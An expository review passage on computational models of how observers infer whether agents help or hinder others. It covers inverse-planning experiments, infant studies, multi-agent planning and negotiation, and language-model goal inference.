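To **hinder** someone is to act with the aim of frustrating them. Suppose Tom wants to go to B and loses the equivalent of 10 steps because Ruth's sofa is in the way. Ruth frustrates him without meaning to, so she isn't hindering him. Now suppose Ana is annoyed with Tom and drags a heavy chair across the way to B to block him, but he is going to A and never notices. Ana is hindering Tom even though he loses nothing, and he has more reason to keep an eye on her than on Ruth.

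### Goals that concern someone else

An observer can infer an intention to help or hinder by inverse planning, if the possible goals it considers include goals about other agents. Baker, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2008), in *Theory-based Social Goal Inference*, began with two simple ones, approaching another agent and avoiding it. In their model, an agent that wants to approach another loses more reward the further it has to walk to reach it, while an agent that wants to avoid another gains reward with distance.

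Twenty people watched short animations of a red and a green dot moving through a maze, and judged whether each dot was approaching the other or avoiding it, or said they couldn't tell. In one layout, red moved towards green even though red had an exit behind it. People judged that red was approaching, presumably because a dot that wanted to escape would have used the exit. Without that exit, the same kind of movement left them unsure, since the only way out might lead past green.

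In three of the layouts, the dots moved identically and only the gaps in the walls differed, yet people's answers changed. The planning model predicted these changes, while a rival model based only on whether the dots were getting closer gave the same answer every time. But the planning model did equally well whether or not its dots anticipated each other's goals, so the experiment couldn't show whether people credit the dots with theory of mind. Baker and colleagues named helping and hindering as the next goals to model.

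### A reward with a plus or minus sign

Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, did this with two agents, Small and Large. Small wants to reach an object. Large may want an object too, or it may want to help or hinder Small. If it has one of these social goals, its reward is

$$R_{\text{Large}}(s,a)=\rho\;\mathbb{E}_{a'}\big[R_{\text{Small}}(s,a')\big]-c(s,a)$$

Here $c(s,a)$ is the cost of Large's action $a$ in state $s$, and the expectation is over the actions $a'$ that Large thinks Small may take. $\rho$ is positive for a helper, so whatever is good for Small is good for Large, and negative for a hinderer. The size of $\rho$ determines how much effort Large will put into helping or hindering.

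The number $\rho$ works like the caring coefficient $\alpha_2$ of the considerate agents described earlier, except that it can be negative. An agent that frustrates others only by accident has a $\rho$ of about 0. The formula has no terms for pushing, clearing a path or stepping aside, since any of these can be the best way to help or hinder, depending on the maze.

To tell whether Large is helping, an observer has to know what Small wants, and usually has to infer that as well:

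1. The observer lists every combination of goals. Small may want a flower or a tree, and Large may want the flower, the tree, to help or to hinder. That makes eight combinations, all equally likely at first.
2. For each of Small's possible goals, the observer works out how Small would act. Small doesn't try to guess what Large wants.
3. For each combination, the observer works out how Large would act, given that Large can predict Small's moves.
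4. The observer compares these predictions with what both agents did, using the Boltzmann rule and Bayes' rule as before.
5. Adding up the combinations in which Large is helping gives the probability that it is.

The full calculation also averages over different strengths of $\rho$ and over different kinds of reward, since an agent may enjoy a flower from across the room but has to stand at a drinking fountain to use it.

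Suppose Ana takes Tom's arm at the junction and steers him one step to the right, towards A. She knows where he is going, and 88% of the time she picks the direction that suits her aim. A helper would usually steer him right if he wanted A, and a hinderer would usually do so if he wanted B. If Ruth sees this step but has no idea where Tom is going, and thinks Ana is equally likely to be helping or hindering, she learns nothing about Ana's aim.

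If Ruth has already seen Tom take one step right by himself, the probability that he wants A is 0.88. The probability that Ana is helping is then $0.88\times0.88+0.12\times0.12\approx0.79$. If Tom has taken two steps right, the probability that Ana is helping is 0.87. Ruth can also infer Tom's goal from Ana's intention. If she knows that Ana wants to hinder Tom, then seeing Ana steer him right raises the probability that he wants B to 0.88.

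### Flowers, trees and boulders

Ullman and colleagues showed 20 adults 24 scenes in a maze, half of them with a movable boulder. Large could push both Small and the boulder, while Small could push nothing and failed to move about 40% of the time. Participants chose which of the four goals they thought Large had at three pauses during each scene and again at the end.

In one scene, Large passes over both the flower and the tree, so it may simply want one of them. When it then steps off and stands in Small's way, people switch to judging that it is hindering Small. In another scene, Large moves the boulder off Small's shortest path, pushes Small onto the flower and leaves Small there.

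The rival model used ten motion cues, such as the distance between the agents and whether that distance was shrinking. The researchers fitted the cues' weights to the participants' answers. The table shows how each model correlated with the average human judgment.

| Judgments about Large | Inverse planning | Motion cues |
|---|---|---|
| It wants the flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| It wants the tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
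| It is helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| It is hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| All four goals | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| All four goals, complete scenes only | 0.97 | 0.77 |

Motion cues were enough to recognise that Large wanted an object, or that it had some social goal, where both models reached a correlation of 0.84. But the cue model was poor at telling helping from hindering, with a correlation of 0.44 compared with 0.73 for inverse planning. It also transferred badly, with a correlation of only 0.42 on the boulder scenes when its weights were fitted to the scenes without a boulder. The researchers gave the planning model some help too, by choosing the range of its reward settings to suit the scenes.

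People sometimes inferred helping when the planning model didn't. In one scene, Large pushes Small one step towards the flower, then goes off to the tree. People took the push as strong evidence of helping. According to the model, Small was already so close to the flower that a helper would not have pushed it. The model also gives a helper no reason to act when the other agent is almost certain to fail, although people often help in such cases.

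Even an observer who plans well can find blocking hard to interpret. Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, used the same model to animate a robot and a cube of cheese that wants to sit on a certain tile. When the robot follows its best plan for hindering, it may sit on the tile itself, and a viewer can't tell whether the robot is obstructing the cheese or wants the tile. The researchers then had a program search for the animation that would make hindering most obvious to an inverse planner. In the resulting animation, the robot pushes the cheese into a corner and blocks its way without stepping on the tile.

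Ruth faces the same difficulty if she finds Ana sitting in the chair that blocks the corridor. She would be more certain that Ana meant to block it if Ana had left the chair there and walked away.

### What the agent could see

An agent can't intend to block another agent if it doesn't know the other is there. Ullman and colleagues avoided this complication by telling participants that both agents knew the whole maze. Tauber and Steyvers (2011) studied it experimentally in *Using Inverse Planning and Theory of Mind for Social Goal Inference*.

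The 28 participants watched 128 animations of a triangle that entered the central room of a small building and then moved off. Another triangle and some loot were in the surrounding rooms, sometimes behind closed doors. One triangle was a cop and the other was a robber who wanted the loot, and participants had to say whether the moving triangle was the cop or the robber. When it moved towards the other triangle through an open door, most of them answered "cop". They were unsure when it moved the same way but the door had been closed. When it moved away, they mostly answered "robber" if it had turned towards the other triangle and had a clear view, but were less certain if it had never looked or if a door had blocked its view.

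The researchers compared four models of the observer. The model that best predicted each participant's judgements assumed that an agent knows where something is only if it has turned towards it and no closed door is in the way. Ignoring which way the agent had turned made the predictions worse, ignoring doors made them worse still, and assuming that the agent knew everything made them worst. The instructions told participants that agents knew only what they could see, so the experiment shows that people can use lines of sight when judging aims, but not that they always do.

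### When strength matters

Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "even a dog knows the difference between being stumbled over and being kicked". This difference is hard to show in a grid, where a push moves someone exactly one square. In *Adventures in Flatland*, Shu, Kryven and colleagues (2020) therefore built a simulated world with mass and force. Its agents are circles that can push, grab and carry things, and some are stronger than others. A weak agent that fails to move an object out of another agent's way may look like one that isn't trying.

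Each agent in Flatland has its own goal, and some also place a positive or negative weight on the other agent's goal. An agent can therefore obstruct the other while fetching something for itself. To interpret a scene, the researchers' program tries combinations of goals, relationships and strengths. It simulates how the circles would move under each combination and gives more weight to the combinations that closely match the animation.

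The researchers had 120 people each judge six of 30 ten-second animations. The program's correlation with their average answers was 0.84 for goals, 0.90 for whether the agents were friendly, neutral or hostile, and 0.75 for which one was stronger. The best of three cue-based models had correlations of 0.09, 0.32 and 0.63, so motion cues helped with strength but were of little use for the rest. The cue-based models did well on the 400 other animations they were trained on. The 30 test animations may have been harder, because the researchers picked them by hand and preferred ambiguous ones.

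Since a program had generated the scenes, the researchers could also compare people's answers with the agents' actual goals and relationships. The correlation was 0.73 for goals and 0.77 for relationships. People were less accurate when the agents were weak, and they sometimes missed that a helper or hinderer also had a goal of its own. For example, someone who makes that mistake may think Ana took the chair Tom was about to use only out of spite, when she also wanted to sit down.

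### Infants and the hill

The early modelling papers cited evidence that even infants recognise helping and hindering. *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, 2007) describes an experiment in which infants watched a character try and fail to climb a hill. A helper bumped it up, and a hinderer bumped it down. After the infants watched this repeatedly, the researchers let them reach for either the helper or the hinderer. Medical Xpress (2007) reported that 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the helper. In a further experiment, infants preferred a helper to a neutral character, and a neutral character to a hinderer.

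Infants might have chosen the helper without working out what the other character wanted. Woo (2023), in *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents*, notes that in such studies the character in need sometimes showed pleasure only in the helping scenes, and that the helper sometimes imitated that character or moved in time with it more than the hinderer did. Any of these differences could have led infants to like the helper.

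The ManyBabies collaboration, a network of infant laboratories, then repeated the hill experiment on a much larger scale in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*. It tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories and analyzed data from 567 of them, aged five and a half to ten and a half months. About 49% of those who saw the climber chose the helper. Others saw the characters push a lifeless object, and about 56% of them chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

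In the 2007 study, 26 of 28 infants chose the helper. If the true share were anywhere near that, the preference would have shown up in a study of this size. The collaboration concludes that the preference is weaker than earlier estimates suggested, develops later, or doesn't exist.

That makes the hill experiment weak evidence that babies prefer helpers. Babies may still recognise hindering, because an infant who understood the scene but didn't mind the hinderer would also choose at random. The adult experiments are unaffected, because people in them said directly what they thought the agents were trying to do.

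### What difference it made

A small child who insists on helping with the shopping may only slow a parent down. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg (2026) use this example in *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making* to distinguish meaning to help from actually helping. An observer can infer the child's intention by inverse planning. They argue that people decide whether the child helped by imagining how the trip would have gone without the child. This is a theory of how people judge one another, but planners make the same comparison when they use the never-acted baseline.

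In their experiments, a red agent has a limited number of steps to reach a star, and a blue agent that can move boxes tries to help or hinder it. Their model judges blue's responsibility for the outcome as follows:

1. It infers from blue's moves how likely blue is to be helping or hindering.
2. It removes blue and simulates red many times. Each simulation begins along red's actual path, may leave it at any step, and from then on lets red choose its own way.
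3. It counts how often the outcome changes from success to failure or the other way round.
4. It adds the results for intention and difference made, each with its own weight.

The first experiment had 200 participants and 30 scenes. In two of the scenes, blue tried to block red and red failed to reach the star. People held blue more responsible in the scene where red would have succeeded without blue. In another scene, blue tried to block red but red reached the star, and people gave blue little responsibility for the success.

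In the second experiment, with 150 participants and 24 scenes, red tried to work out what blue wanted, and blue could exploit this. For instance, blue walks up to a box, picks it up as if to clear the way, then leaves it where it is, so red has to turn back and runs out of time. Blue frustrates red mainly by giving it a false belief.

Separate groups of 50 people judged blue's intention, whether red would have succeeded without blue, and blue's responsibility. The table shows how well the first two groups' answers, alone or together, predicted the third group's judgments of responsibility.

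| Predictor of responsibility | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Intention and difference made | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Intention only | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Difference made only | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Visible features, such as the outcome and number of steps | 0.65 | 0.50 |

In the first experiment, a model combining intention with the difference an action made fitted the answers only slightly better than intention alone, though it best predicted 30 of the 50 individuals. In the second, the combined model best predicted the average answer but only 14 of the 50 individuals. Intention alone or difference alone better predicted the others, so the average may combine people who judge in different ways.

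A third experiment, with 100 people, also measured how responsible they held red for its own failure. Red met the same blue twice in the same maze, and blue behaved the same way both times. Half of the participants saw only the second meeting, in which red always failed. They rated red's responsibility at 44 out of 100 on average, compared with 73 among those who had also seen the first meeting. People blamed red for not having learned either to rely on blue's help or to avoid being blocked again.

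These participants rated responsibility, which isn't quite the same as saying whether blue helped or hindered. The simulation also measures only whether red succeeds or fails. If blue makes red take a long detour but red still arrives in time, blue made no difference by this measure, although it set red back. Imagining what would have happened without blue is also only one possible comparison. Wu and colleagues note that people may instead imagine someone else in blue's place, and leave open how people choose which comparison to make.

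People seem to use what they learned from the event when they make such comparisons. In *That was close! A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments about decisions* (2022), the same three researchers asked people to judge whether an agent succeeded or failed because of the path it took. Judgments about what would have happened on another path explained people's answers better than judgments about what would happen if the agent took a given path.

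### What a planner misses by tracking only outcomes

When Ruth judges her own plan, she may need to consider only the losses it causes. She already knows that she isn't trying to stop Tom, and her good intentions don't help him reach B.

Ruth needs to know other people's intentions to predict what they will do next. Tom has lost nothing because of Ana's chair, so a planner that records only his losses has no reason to watch her. But if Ana discovers that he is going to A, she may move the chair there. If Ruth finds one of Tom's routes blocked and clears another for him, that solves the problem as long as Ana blocked the first by accident. If Ana did it on purpose, she will probably block the second one too. A planner that tracks only losses would also trust a blue agent that picks up a box and pretends to clear the way, because the red agent has lost nothing yet.

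People also assign blame in a way that such a planner can't predict. In Wu and colleagues' third experiment, participants judged only scenes in which red failed, but they rated blue's responsibility at 80 out of 100 when blue had hindered red and at 30 when blue had tried to help. If Ruth's sofa blocks Tom, how he treats her will probably depend on whether he thinks she knew where he was going.

He may also wrongly decide that Ruth is trying to hinder him and then avoid any corridor she is in, even when she has left it clear. A count of blocked routes would not include the time he loses this way. Ruth can prevent this mistake by telling him why she is moving the sofa.

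## Agents that plan at the same time

In most of the cases so far, Tom acted after Ruth had finished, or acted regardless of what she did. Now suppose they are walking towards each other from opposite ends of a corridor that is too narrow for two. Each can walk on, or wait at the end until the other has come through. Whoever waits loses 3 steps. If both walk on, they block each other in the middle, and each loses 10 steps resolving it.

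If $p$ is the probability that Tom walks on, Ruth's expected loss from walking on is $10p$, so she should walk on only if $p$ is below 0.3. But Tom is making the same calculation about her, so whether he walks on depends on what he thinks she will do. To estimate $p$, she therefore has to estimate how likely he thinks she is to walk on.

Being considerate doesn't solve this problem. If she counts Tom's losses as her own, she walks on only when $p$ is below 0.15. If two people both reason this way and each expects the other to walk on, both will wait at opposite ends of the corridor even though it is empty.

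### Reasoning level by level

One way to make the problem manageable is to start with someone who doesn't think about the other person at all:

- At level 0, Tom ignores Ruth and walks on.
- At level 1, Ruth expects a level-0 Tom, so she waits.
- At level 2, Tom expects a level-1 Ruth, so he walks on.
- At level 3, Ruth expects a level-2 Tom, so she waits.

The answer alternates between waiting and going from one level to the next, so reasoning at a higher level doesn't settle it. If both agents are at level 1, both wait. If both are at level 2, each expects the other to wait, so both go and they meet in the middle.

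Game theorists often look instead for a **Nash equilibrium**, a set of plans in which no agent could do better by changing only its own plan. The corridor has one equilibrium in which Ruth waits and another in which Tom does, and the definition gives no way to choose between them. In *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011, first published in 2005), Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi object to equilibria for this reason, and because an equilibrium doesn't specify what an agent should do when it thinks the others may not follow it. They have each agent model the others and choose its best response to what it expects them to do.

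Their formal version is the **interactive partially observable Markov decision process**, or I-POMDP. It extends the model used earlier for the student looking for a food truck. In that earlier model, an agent can include other agents only as noise. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate this limitation with a game in which a player listens at two doors to find out which one hides a tiger. If someone else may open a door between two growls, the growls give the player less information, and a player who treats that person as noise can never learn their habits.

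In an I-POMDP, agent $i$ instead has beliefs about pairs, each made up of a physical state and a model of the other agent $j$:

$$IS_i=S\times M_j,\qquad m_j=\langle h_j,f_j,O_j\rangle$$

$S$ is the set of physical states and $M_j$ is the set of possible models of $j$. In each model $m_j$, $h_j$ is what $j$ has observed so far, $f_j$ gives the probability of each of $j$'s actions after any history of observations, and $O_j$ describes how $j$ gets its observations. A model can be as crude as "every action is equally likely". It can also give $j$ its own preferences and beliefs, including beliefs about $i$, which may cover what $i$ believes about $j$. When Ruth sees Tom slow down, she updates her beliefs about where he is, what he wants and what he thinks she will do, all at once.

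### Why the depth has to stop somewhere

This nesting can go on forever, so in general a program can only approximate the best plan. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) gives three reasons why even approximating it takes a lot of computation. The agent must assign probabilities to the other agent's possible beliefs as well as to physical states. Its plan must cover every sequence of observations it might make, and with only two possible observations per step, there are 1,024 sequences after ten steps. Nested reasoning makes both problems worse. If Ruth considers ten possible Toms, each of whom considers ten possible Ruths, each of whom considers ten possible Toms, she must track a thousand chains of belief.

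Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, reduce the computation needed to track beliefs by following a random sample of them at each level. Their method doesn't reduce the number of plans to compare.

The usual remedy is to fix the depth of the reasoning. At two levels, Ruth has a hundred chains to follow instead of a thousand, and the reasoning ends with someone who doesn't model anyone. But she will misjudge Tom if he reasons through more levels than her limit allows.

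Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind*, let an agent learn how deeply others reason. They assume that levels follow a Poisson distribution, which makes high levels rare, with an average of $\lambda$. The agent starts with a guess of $a/b$ for this average. After $m$ meetings in which the other played at levels $k_1,\dots,k_m$, the new estimate is

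$$\lambda'=\frac{a+\sum_r k_r}{b+m}$$

If Ruth starts with $a=b=2$, she expects an average level of 1. If Tom then plays at levels 0, 0 and 1, her estimate drops to 0.6.

There are two ways to build the levels in this framework. In the first, an agent assumes that everyone else is exactly one level below it. In the second, it assumes that the others are spread over all the lower levels in Poisson proportions. The choice can change what Ruth does in the corridor. At level 2 in the first version, she expects Tom to wait, so she walks on. In the second version, with $\lambda=1$, she thinks he is equally likely to be at level 0 or level 1. She therefore expects him to walk on with probability 0.5, so she waits.

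Both versions reduce the problem to a series of ordinary Markov decision processes, about one per level, which standard methods can solve. The first version solves them once, while the second has to solve them again whenever the estimate of $\lambda$ changes. The second version also has to approximate the best response to an opponent of unknown level, because no general method is guaranteed to find it exactly. It calculates the value of each action against each level separately, then averages the results. As with the assistant in the gem maze that assumed it was about to learn the player's goal, this gives the agent no reason to act just to find out its opponent's level.

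Zhu and colleagues report no experiments. In the corridor example, the update requires Ruth to know which level Tom played at, but if he walks on, he could be at level 0, 2 or 4. She must also already know his rewards to calculate what he would do at each level, because the framework has no step for learning them.

Reasoning by levels also leaves out people who act as a team. *Theory of Minds* (Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) adds a kind of planning in which each member works out what a single mind controlling the whole team would do, then carries out its own part. An observer can combine this with best responses to infer who is working with whom, for example which two of three hunters are cornering a stag that neither could catch alone. In the corridor, a team would see that one person should wait, at a total cost of 3. But the two ways of doing this are equally good, and the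 method breaks ties at random, so Ruth and Tom could still each pick the plan in which the other waits. To settle who waits, they need to follow a convention or talk to each other.

### Swapping corners

In *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025) tested a single level of such reasoning in a simulation. In active inference, an agent prefers actions it expects to produce observations it wants or to reduce its uncertainty, and it scores each action on both together. Their agent also keeps a separate record of what the other agent believes. To plan a step, it predicts what the other will probably do, considers its own options in each case, predicts what both will then see, and repeats this for later steps.

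Two agents, red and purple, start at opposite corners of a three-by-three grid and want to swap places. The shortest route for both is through the centre, but if they enter the same square, they get stuck for good. Without theory of mind, each plans as though the other moved at random. Both head for the centre and neither reaches its goal. When red has theory of mind, it predicts that purple will go through the centre, so it goes round, although nobody gave it a preference for avoiding collisions.

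In a second task, both agents know of one apple. Without theory of mind, both go for it and one gets nothing. With theory of mind, red leaves that apple to purple and finds another.

Red's detour spares purple a collision, but red takes it only because the collision would stop red too. Red's preferences wouldn't keep it from taking an apple it was sure of reaching first. The researchers also told red what purple wanted, and gave theory of mind only to red. If purple had reasoned the same way, each would have expected the other to take the centre, and both would probably have gone round. The paper gives example runs for each task but no statistics over many runs, so it shows that the method can work but not how often it does.

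### When the goals cannot all be met

Red and purple could both succeed because there was a way round. In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein analyse how to tell such cases from those in which someone has to lose. In one of their examples, a couple shares one car. Each would drive to work if they lived alone, but whoever takes the car leaves the other without it. If the husband drops his wife off and drives on, both get to work, though his journey is longer than if he drove alone.

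Let $G_1$ and $G_2$ be the sets of states that the two agents would accept. A joint plan $J$ says what both of them do, and $c(J)_i$ is the cost of agent $i$'s part. The worth $w_i$ is the most that agent $i$ would pay to reach its goal. The agents can agree on a plan that satisfies both if some $J$ ends in a state that belongs to both sets and

$$w_1+w_2\ge c(J)_1+c(J)_2,\qquad \min(w_1,w_2)\ge\min\big(c(J)_1,c(J)_2\big)$$

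The first condition means the plan is worth the total effort it takes. The second means that even for the agent that cares less, the part that takes less effort is worth doing.

If such a plan exists and Ruth blocks Tom's goal anyway, the frustration is **avoidable**. It is **unavoidable** if no state satisfies both of them, if they cannot reach any state that does, or if reaching one would take more effort than they are willing to make. If Ana's goal is for Tom to fail, the frustration is unavoidable by definition, because her goal is met exactly when his isn't.

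The search for a goal-preserving plan described earlier can miss this kind of avoidable frustration because it covers only what Ruth could do by herself before anyone else has a turn. The couple's solution needs both of them in the car.

Even when two agents can both achieve their goals, they may have to decide who does the extra work. In one of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's examples, the best joint plan has two parts, which cost 6 and 2. The goals are worth 3 to the first agent and 6 to the second. They draw lots, giving the first agent a seven in eight chance of getting the part that costs 2, so each can expect to gain 0.5. The agent that values its goal more does more of the work on average, which gives both agents a reason to understate how much they value their goals. Goal inference is of limited help here. For example, two drivers at a junction can see from each other's lanes where they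 are going, but not how much either wants to get there.

When someone has to lose, the agents can toss a coin. Zlotkin and Rosenschein choose the odds that maximise the product of the two expected gains. If $p$ is now the first agent's chance of winning and $c_i$ is what it would cost agent $i$ to reach its goal alone, the product is

$$p(1-p)(w_1-c_1)(w_2-c_2)$$

This is largest at $p=0.5$, whatever the stakes. The total would be higher if the agent with more to gain always won, but Zlotkin and Rosenschein don't consider that fair.

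When only one of two agents can achieve its complete goal, negotiation can still help them achieve the part their goals share. Suppose two agents want a block in different places, and both also want two other blocks swapped. Each values its complete goal at 12 units of work and would need 10 to achieve it alone. If they toss a coin to decide whose goal to pursue before doing any work, each can expect to gain $0.5\times(12-10)=1$. If they first do the swap together, using 2 units each, the winner needs only 2 more, and each can expect to gain $0.5\times(12-2)-2=3$. The paper gives 4 for this case, but that figure omits the loser's work on the swap, which the paper's own formula includes.

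The same kind of deal can make one agent lose even when a plan exists that satisfies both. In another example, such a plan gives each agent an expected gain of 2, but doing the shared part and tossing a coin for the rest gives each 4, so both prefer to gamble. This happens only when the goals are worth little more than the effort of achieving them. A planner meant to avoid frustrating others then has to decide whether another agent's loss counts as frustration if that agent freely accepted the risk.

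All this assumes that agents keep their promises, that someone can compare their gains, and that either agent could do either part with the same effort. The last assumption fails for Tom if one part involves the top shelf.

### Inferring several goals at once

Suppose one car follows another along a single-lane road at the same speed. The rear driver may want to go much faster but be stuck behind the car in front. An observer who considers only the rear car would conclude that its driver wants to go at that speed, and would miss any frustration.

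An **inverse game** avoids this mistake by treating the drivers' behavior as the joint result of all their goals. For any set of goals, a program can work out an equilibrium, in which each driver's path is the best one given the others' paths. The observer then looks for goals whose equilibrium matches what the cars did. If the front car is slow, many desired speeds for the rear driver lead to the same equilibrium, so the observer knows it can't tell which of those speeds the rear driver wants.

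Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026) keep track of that uncertainty in *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations*. Earlier methods mostly used a maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning the goals that made the observed movements most likely. Jain and colleagues train a neural network on recorded interactions without labels for the drivers' goals, with a game-solving program built into the training. The network learns how common each goal is and then produces a thousand plausible guesses about a new driver in about 7 milliseconds. On the single-lane road, the guesses clustered around the rear driver's true desired speed when the road ahead was clear and spread out when the front car was in the way.

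The main test was a simulated junction where an oncoming car either went straight or turned left across the robot car's path. The table shows how often the robot collided with a car that turned left. A collision means that the robot came closer to the other car than a robot that knew the other car's goal ever did.

| How the robot used its information | Other car gets there first | Robot gets there first |
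|---|---|---|
| Plans with the whole distribution | 0.0% | 0.86% |
| Plans with the best guess from that distribution | 0.78% | 2.24% |
| Maximum likelihood, random starting guess | 17.05% | 7.59% |
| Maximum likelihood, starting guess from the learned distribution | 16.28% | 6.03% |
| Guesses from how common each goal is, ignoring what the car does | 17.83% | 7.59% |

Before the other car reaches the junction, both goals explain its movements equally well. The maximum-likelihood method picks one more or less arbitrarily, and the robot may then commit to driving through. When the other car reached the junction first, the method did hardly better than ignoring that car's movements altogether.

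Most of the improvement comes from replacing maximum likelihood with the Bayesian estimate. Using the whole distribution instead of its best guess adds less, and the evidence for that gain is weaker. The percentages in the first column are consistent with 129 trials, so the difference between 0.78% and zero is probably one collision. Those in the second column are consistent with 580 trials, with 13 collisions for the best guess and 5 for the whole distribution. Planning for both possibilities also made the robot slightly too cautious in a few runs where the other car went straight.

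The method can also use images. When the other car's colour indicated its intention, as a turn signal would, the rate of collisions with left-turning cars that arrived first was 0% for a robot that saw the colour and 1.57% for one that saw only movements.

In all these tests, a program drove the other car, using the same kind of game as the robot. Real drivers may not behave as the equilibrium predicts, and the observer would then misread them. The robot also minimises only its own costs. It gives way to avoid a crash but, unlike the courteous cars described earlier, doesn't count the other driver's delay.

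### Frustration that nobody causes alone

A warehouse robot can carry a large shelf through a narrow corridor without bothering anyone, but if several do so at once, people can't get through. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) studies such side effects, which arise only from what the robots do together.

Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if one robot had never acted gives odd results here. Suppose two large shelves are enough to block the corridor. If two robots are in it, each carrying a shelf, removing either robot and its shelf would clear the way, so each robot seems responsible for the whole blockage. If there are three, removing any one leaves the corridor blocked, so no robot seems responsible.

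Rustagi and Saisubramanian's method, RECON, divides a single penalty among the robots:

1. Each robot plans its own task without considering the others.
2. A central monitor calculates the penalty for the combined result.
3. For each robot, the program asks how low the penalty could have been if only that robot's contribution had been different, for example if it had carried a smaller shelf.
4. It gives each robot a share of the penalty, with larger shares for robots that could have reduced it more.
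5. The robots plan again, putting their tasks first and their shares of the penalty second.

If $R(s)$ is the penalty in state $s$, $R^{*}$ the highest possible penalty, and $R_i^{\min}(s)$ the lowest that robot $i$ could have brought about, then, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, robot $i$'s share is

$$B_i(s)=\frac{b_i(s)}{\sum_j b_j(s)}\,R(s),\qquad b_i(s)=\tfrac12\big(R^{*}+R(s)-R_i^{\min}(s)\big)$$

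None of the three robots in the blocked corridor could have changed the result alone, so they all get equal shares of the blame. That seems reasonable, but the term $R^{*}$ that produces the equal split also assigns blame to robots that don't deserve it. Suppose the penalty is 8 out of a possible 10. One robot could have reduced it to 5, and another could have done nothing about it. The first gets 4.5 of the 8, and the second still gets 3.5.

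In simulations of a warehouse, a kitchen and a seabed with fragile coral, RECON reduced the penalty more than the other methods tested, even when only half of the robots changed their plans. With 100 robots, the calculation took about 12 minutes for the warehouse and nearly three and a half hours for the kitchen.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian also ran a version of the coral task with two real robots, on a map where some side effects were unavoidable. This time RECON included a learned model that extended the penalties to situations the robots hadn't yet encountered. The robots spent 10% of their time in states with side effects, compared with 40% when they considered only their own tasks. An adapted version of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' considerate reward did even worse, at 47%. Rustagi and Saisubramanian attribute this to the joint penalty being small when few robots share the space,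 which makes each robot less careful.

Designers or human feedback must supply the penalty in advance, and the monitor doesn't infer what the people in the corridor want. The robots also put their tasks first, so if every efficient route leads through the corridor, they will keep blocking it regardless of how the method divides the blame.

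## Language models as judges of what others want

Ruth comes home to find that Tom has put six wine glasses on the kitchen table and is on the phone, telling someone to come any time after seven. He is obviously having people round, so she shouldn't spread her tax papers over the table. A planner would miss this if its list of Tom's possible goals covered only the dishes he cooks for himself. A language model can propose goals that aren't on the list, and it can combine Tom's words, the glasses and the time as evidence.

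In LIRAS, which builds formal models from descriptions, a language model described the scene and a separate program inferred the goal. In other designs, the language model does part or all of the inference.

### Asking the model directly

The simplest design has three steps:

1. A person or a program describes the scene in text or pictures, including what someone has done and said.
2. The model receives a question about that person's goal or belief, or an instruction to list possible goals with a probability for each.
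3. The model answers, sometimes after writing out its reasoning.

The MMToM-QA benchmark consists of two-choice questions about people looking for things at home. For example, if Mary has been trying to get a dish bowl and walks from the bedroom towards the kitchen, does she think there is a bowl in the kitchen? *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, got 44% of the questions right, which is worse than guessing.

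Two ways to improve on this are to make the model reason in stages and to give it a richer description. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) compares them on 400 episodes in which a person does some household tasks and then gives a robot a vague instruction. In the staged version, the model works out the person's goal and then decides what the robot should do. For the richer description, other models use the same text to generate a short narrative and a picture for each of the person's actions.

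They tested four models, from the small Qwen2.5-Omni-3B to GPT-5, at four levels of ambiguity. None of the 16 comparisons showed a significant difference between the two versions. With 100 episodes per level, they could have missed a small difference, but the result makes sense because a picture generated from a description can't reveal anything about the person that the description left out, though a camera image might.

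Results depended mainly on the model and on how ambiguous the instruction was. At the hardest level, the episode doesn't contain enough information to determine what the person wants without strong assumptions about their preferences, so a planner has to ask the person.

### Using the model inside Bayes' rule

AutoToM keeps the inverse planning described earlier but has a language model supply its parts:

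1. The language model extracts what an observer could see or hear, such as the state of the scene, the actions and the speech, and puts it in order of time.
2. It proposes which mental variables matter for the question. These may include a goal, a belief, what the person has observed, or what they think about someone else's mind.
3. It suggests a few possible values for each variable, and the program drops the unlikely ones.
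4. It estimates the probabilities that Bayes' rule needs, such as how likely an action is given a certain belief and goal. The program combines them.
5. If the answer is still too uncertain, the program adds another mental variable or looks further back in time, then tries again.

To decide whether to continue, the program scores its current model of the person:

$$U=-H-\alpha\,|M|$$

$H$ is the entropy of the answer, which is 0 when the program gives one answer a probability of 1. $|M|$ is the number of mental variables, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for each one.

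In one example, a florist called Kavya sees some fresh roses. A monkey then damages them without her knowing, and she starts to make a bouquet with them. The program has to judge whether she thinks the roses are fresh. It first leaves out what she is doing and gives each answer a probability of 0.50. The entropy is 0.693 and the penalty is 0.04, so the score is −0.733, just below the threshold of −0.693. The program then adds her action and goal. She wants a beautiful bouquet, so using these roses is evidence that she thinks they are fresh.

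This score rises with the program's certainty, whether or not the answer is correct. If the language model proposes only two reasons for the glasses on Tom's table and neither is a party, the program can assign a high probability to one of them and stop, just as Ruth became sure of A when Tom was heading for C. Zhang and colleagues also found that the language model sometimes proposes irrelevant possibilities, omits a relevant mental variable, or misestimates probabilities when several possibilities are similar.

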